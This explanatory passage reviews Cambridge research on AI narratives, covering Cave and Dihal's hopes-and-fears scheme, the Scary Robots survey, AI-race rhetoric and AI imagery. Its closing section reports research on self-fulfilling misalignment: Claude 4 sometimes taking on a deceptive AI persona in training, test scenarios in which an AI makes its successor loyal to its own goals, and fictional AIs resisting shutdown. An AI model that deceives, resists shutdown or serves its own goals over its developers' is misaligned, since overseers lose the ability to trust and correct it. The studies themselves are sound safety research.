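Stephen Cave, CFI's director, and Kanta Dihal, a literary scholar, tried to classify what people imagine AI will do. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces such ideas back to the golden handmaidens who help the god Hephaestus in Homer's *Iliad*. It also retells a legend that the philosopher René Descartes had a clockwork copy made of his dead daughter and took it to sea. Sailors found it, and when it sat up to greet them, they threw it overboard. The legend is probably false, but it combines a hope of overcoming death with horror at the result.

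The full scheme appeared the following year in Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, which draws on 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. The scheme pairs each of four hopes with the fear that accompanies it.

| Hope | Fear | A story that contains both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *Be Right Back* (2013): a woman orders a copy of her dead partner, which isn't really him |
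| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *WALL·E* (2008): machines do everything, and people can hardly walk |
| Gratification: AI fulfills people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his operating system |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the AI turns on its owners | *The Terminator* (1984): a military defense network attacks humanity |

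Control connects the two sides of each pair. To be a perfect soldier or companion, a machine would need a mind of its own, and it could then refuse. Cave and Dihal say people want such machines to be "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". The off-switch game deals with the same problem of a machine that can refuse.

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) fits the scheme badly. A company sells digital creatures that learn much as children do, and then goes out of business. The people who raised them must decide how much to sacrifice to keep them running, and whether to let another company turn copies of them into sexual partners. Gratification and alienation are the closest categories, because some owners' relationships with other people suffer. But the story is mainly about what people owe the creatures, and none of the eight categories covers what people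 might do to AI, since all of them concern what AI might do for people or to them.

If losing control turns hope into fear, Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels should be much more frightening than they are. Their human characters live long, comfortable lives under the care of machines called Minds, which they can't control, and most of them are content. The scheme therefore works better as a description of common plots than as a complete list of what people could hope for or fear. It is also based on works from English-speaking Western culture, and other works might have produced different pairs.

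### The "Scary Robots" survey

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online for *Scary Robots* (2019) to find out how far the British public shared these ideas. They drew respondents from a market research panel run for the BBC, where Coughlan worked, and weighted the answers to match the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI described it in their own words and then read eight statements, one for each hope and fear. The statement for gratification was that AI might become the perfect friend, always ready to listen and to meet every desire.

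Respondents rated their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 1–3 count as concerned and 8–10 as excited. "Likely to come true" covers the top three scores on a similar scale.

| Idea | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
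| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Dominance worried twice as many people as it excited, which shows a weakness in calling it a hope. A general may hope for stronger weapons, but they threaten anyone they might be used against, even if the machines never rebel.

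Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 42% gave a plausible description and 25% mentioned robots. Some wrote only a word or two, such as "creepy". Almost 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, and many blamed companies or politicians who wouldn't listen to them.

Cave and colleagues took the results as some support for the pairs, since people had usually heard of a hope about as often as the matching fear. That holds for ease and obsolescence, but uprising was 14 points better known than dominance. The researchers acknowledged that the statement about obsolescence overlapped with the one about alienation, because it mentioned relationships and socializing as well as jobs.

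### Whether stories change minds

The survey measured what people had heard and how they felt, but not where their feelings came from. If viewers of *The Terminator* were more worried about AI than other people, the film might have caused the worry, or worried people might be more likely to watch it. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI, but that doesn't rule out fiction's influence, because people often forget where they picked up an idea.

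Among poorer and less educated respondents, 39% had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47% of better-off respondents. Cave and colleagues had expected the poorer and less educated group to be especially familiar with it, because British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with pictures of the Terminator. The result counts against a simple link between exposure and awareness.

In a 2018 study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found more opposition among people who had seen many films about frightening armed machines. Reminding people of such films just before asking about the weapons increased opposition mainly among those who had already seen a lot of them. The study randomized who got the reminder but not who had seen the films, so the films themselves may not have caused the greater opposition among frequent viewers.

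In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot after telling them that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy and empathetic. This is good evidence that a description can change how someone experiences an AI system. But reading a sentence minutes before a conversation is very different from watching films over a lifetime, and neither experiment tested the project's larger claim that stories alter regulation and research funding.

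### The language of an "AI race"

Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied similar reasoning to political language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the danger of talking about AI as a race, the danger of actually racing, and the danger of someone winning. The danger from talk can exist without the others. Suppose two countries that are not racing each plan a year of safety testing, and one government announces that it must win the AI race. The other country cuts its testing to six months to avoid falling behind, and the first country then does the same, which makes both less safe.

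The Oxford model of a race assumes the competition exists and calculates its effects, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked how talk of a race could help create one. They suggested describing AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone, and thought researchers could help change how people talk about it.

One objection is that the competition was already real. China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a government that believes a rival is ahead won't slow down because of a gentler metaphor. Governments use the language of races mostly when they are already competing, so it is hard to tell how much the language adds to the competition. The advice didn't prevail, and the Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*.

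### Robots, race and pictures

The 2018 report had noted that stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with European features. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal found the same pattern in humanoid robots, voice assistants and films. They argued that white people in English-speaking countries often treat being white as the default, and that a racist tradition associates whiteness with intelligence and power, the qualities people expect of AI. They also suggested that imagining white machines as servants lets people picture a comfortable future with no people of color in it, even as workers.

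Robots' plastic may be white for the same reason that refrigerators are, but that would not explain their facial features or voices. In a 2018 study, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that most participants assigned a race to robots that differed only in color. It remains uncertain how much these perceptions affect real decisions, such as whether to apply for a job in AI.

CFI later compared cultures in its Global AI Narratives project, and Cave and Dihal edited a book on the subject, *Imagining AI* (2023). The Royal Society had already pointed out that the best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat, rather than the Terminator. Such contrasts show that people can tell stories about AI that don't involve violent rebellion, though one popular character is poor evidence of what a whole country thinks.

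The project's clearest practical result is work on how AI is pictured. Better Images of AI, a collaboration that includes CFI, offers free alternatives to the usual glowing brains and white robots. In 2023, Dihal and Tania Duarte wrote a guide for people who choose or make images of AI. This work grew directly out of the project, through Dihal. Researchers elsewhere have also studied AI narratives. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb credits the Cambridge and Royal Society research and asks which stories about AI nobody is telling.

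Influence on policy is harder to establish. A House of Lords committee concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", which resembles the project's main argument. But the committee published its report in April 2018, months before the Royal Society's, so the finished Royal Society report can't have been the source of that conclusion.

### Stories as training data

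Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about how AI might deceive people. Some researchers worry that a model asked to act as an AI will behave like the AIs they describe, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, calling it "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

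Some evidence already existed. Transformer reports that during training, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI. The character came from one of the company's own safety experiments rather than from fiction, and the model had probably learned it from published transcripts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, including stories about villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

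The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents had described situations similar to about two-thirds of these. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training as an assistant.

| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
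|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behavior | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered. The bad examples had much less effect. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance.

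All four models then went through the same assistant training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. However, adding the bad examples only near the end of the initial training made the finished assistant worse.

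These results support the general idea but are weak evidence about science fiction in particular, because the filter also removed news and research, and either the stories or this other material could have caused the improvement. Tice and colleagues also tested fiction separately, using more than 5,000 old stories rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. The stories worked far less well than documents about situations like those in the test, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things, or because the documents were so similar to the test questions.

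The models were also small, and they were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Each model took about 20,000 hours to train on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. In another test, good examples in the initial training text didn't prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

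A science fiction writer who read Transformer's article offered another explanation for bad behavior. Fictional AIs resist shutdown because staying on helps them achieve their goals, and a real AI could work that out without learning it from fiction. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, and the experiment doesn't refute it. The models were too weak to pursue long-term plans, so their answers mostly show what they had learned to expect of an AI.

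If the effect is real, developers could remove some texts, label them as examples of bad behavior, or add better ones, so people would not have to stop writing about the dangers. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the disaster scenario *AI 2027*, argues that one more story hardly matters among the thousands of existing ones, and that companies can clean their training data if necessary. The experiment also supports adding good examples rather than staying silent, since adding them worked much better than removing the discussion.

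This research seems to have arisen independently of the AI Narratives project. Tice and colleagues say they were strongly influenced by essays by Turner, Joe Carlsmith and two pseudonymous writers, Janus and nostalgebraist. They don't cite Cave, Dihal or their colleague Sarah Dillon. Turner is connected to the early work described here because he developed attainable utility preservation with Hadfield-Menell, but that method has nothing to do with stories.

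The Cambridge group had nevertheless come close to the idea. A member of the project said in *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature published with the 2018 report, that more diverse stories could influence the "language and data" that go into AI systems. The project otherwise concentrated on how stories might change the way people build, buy or regulate AI.
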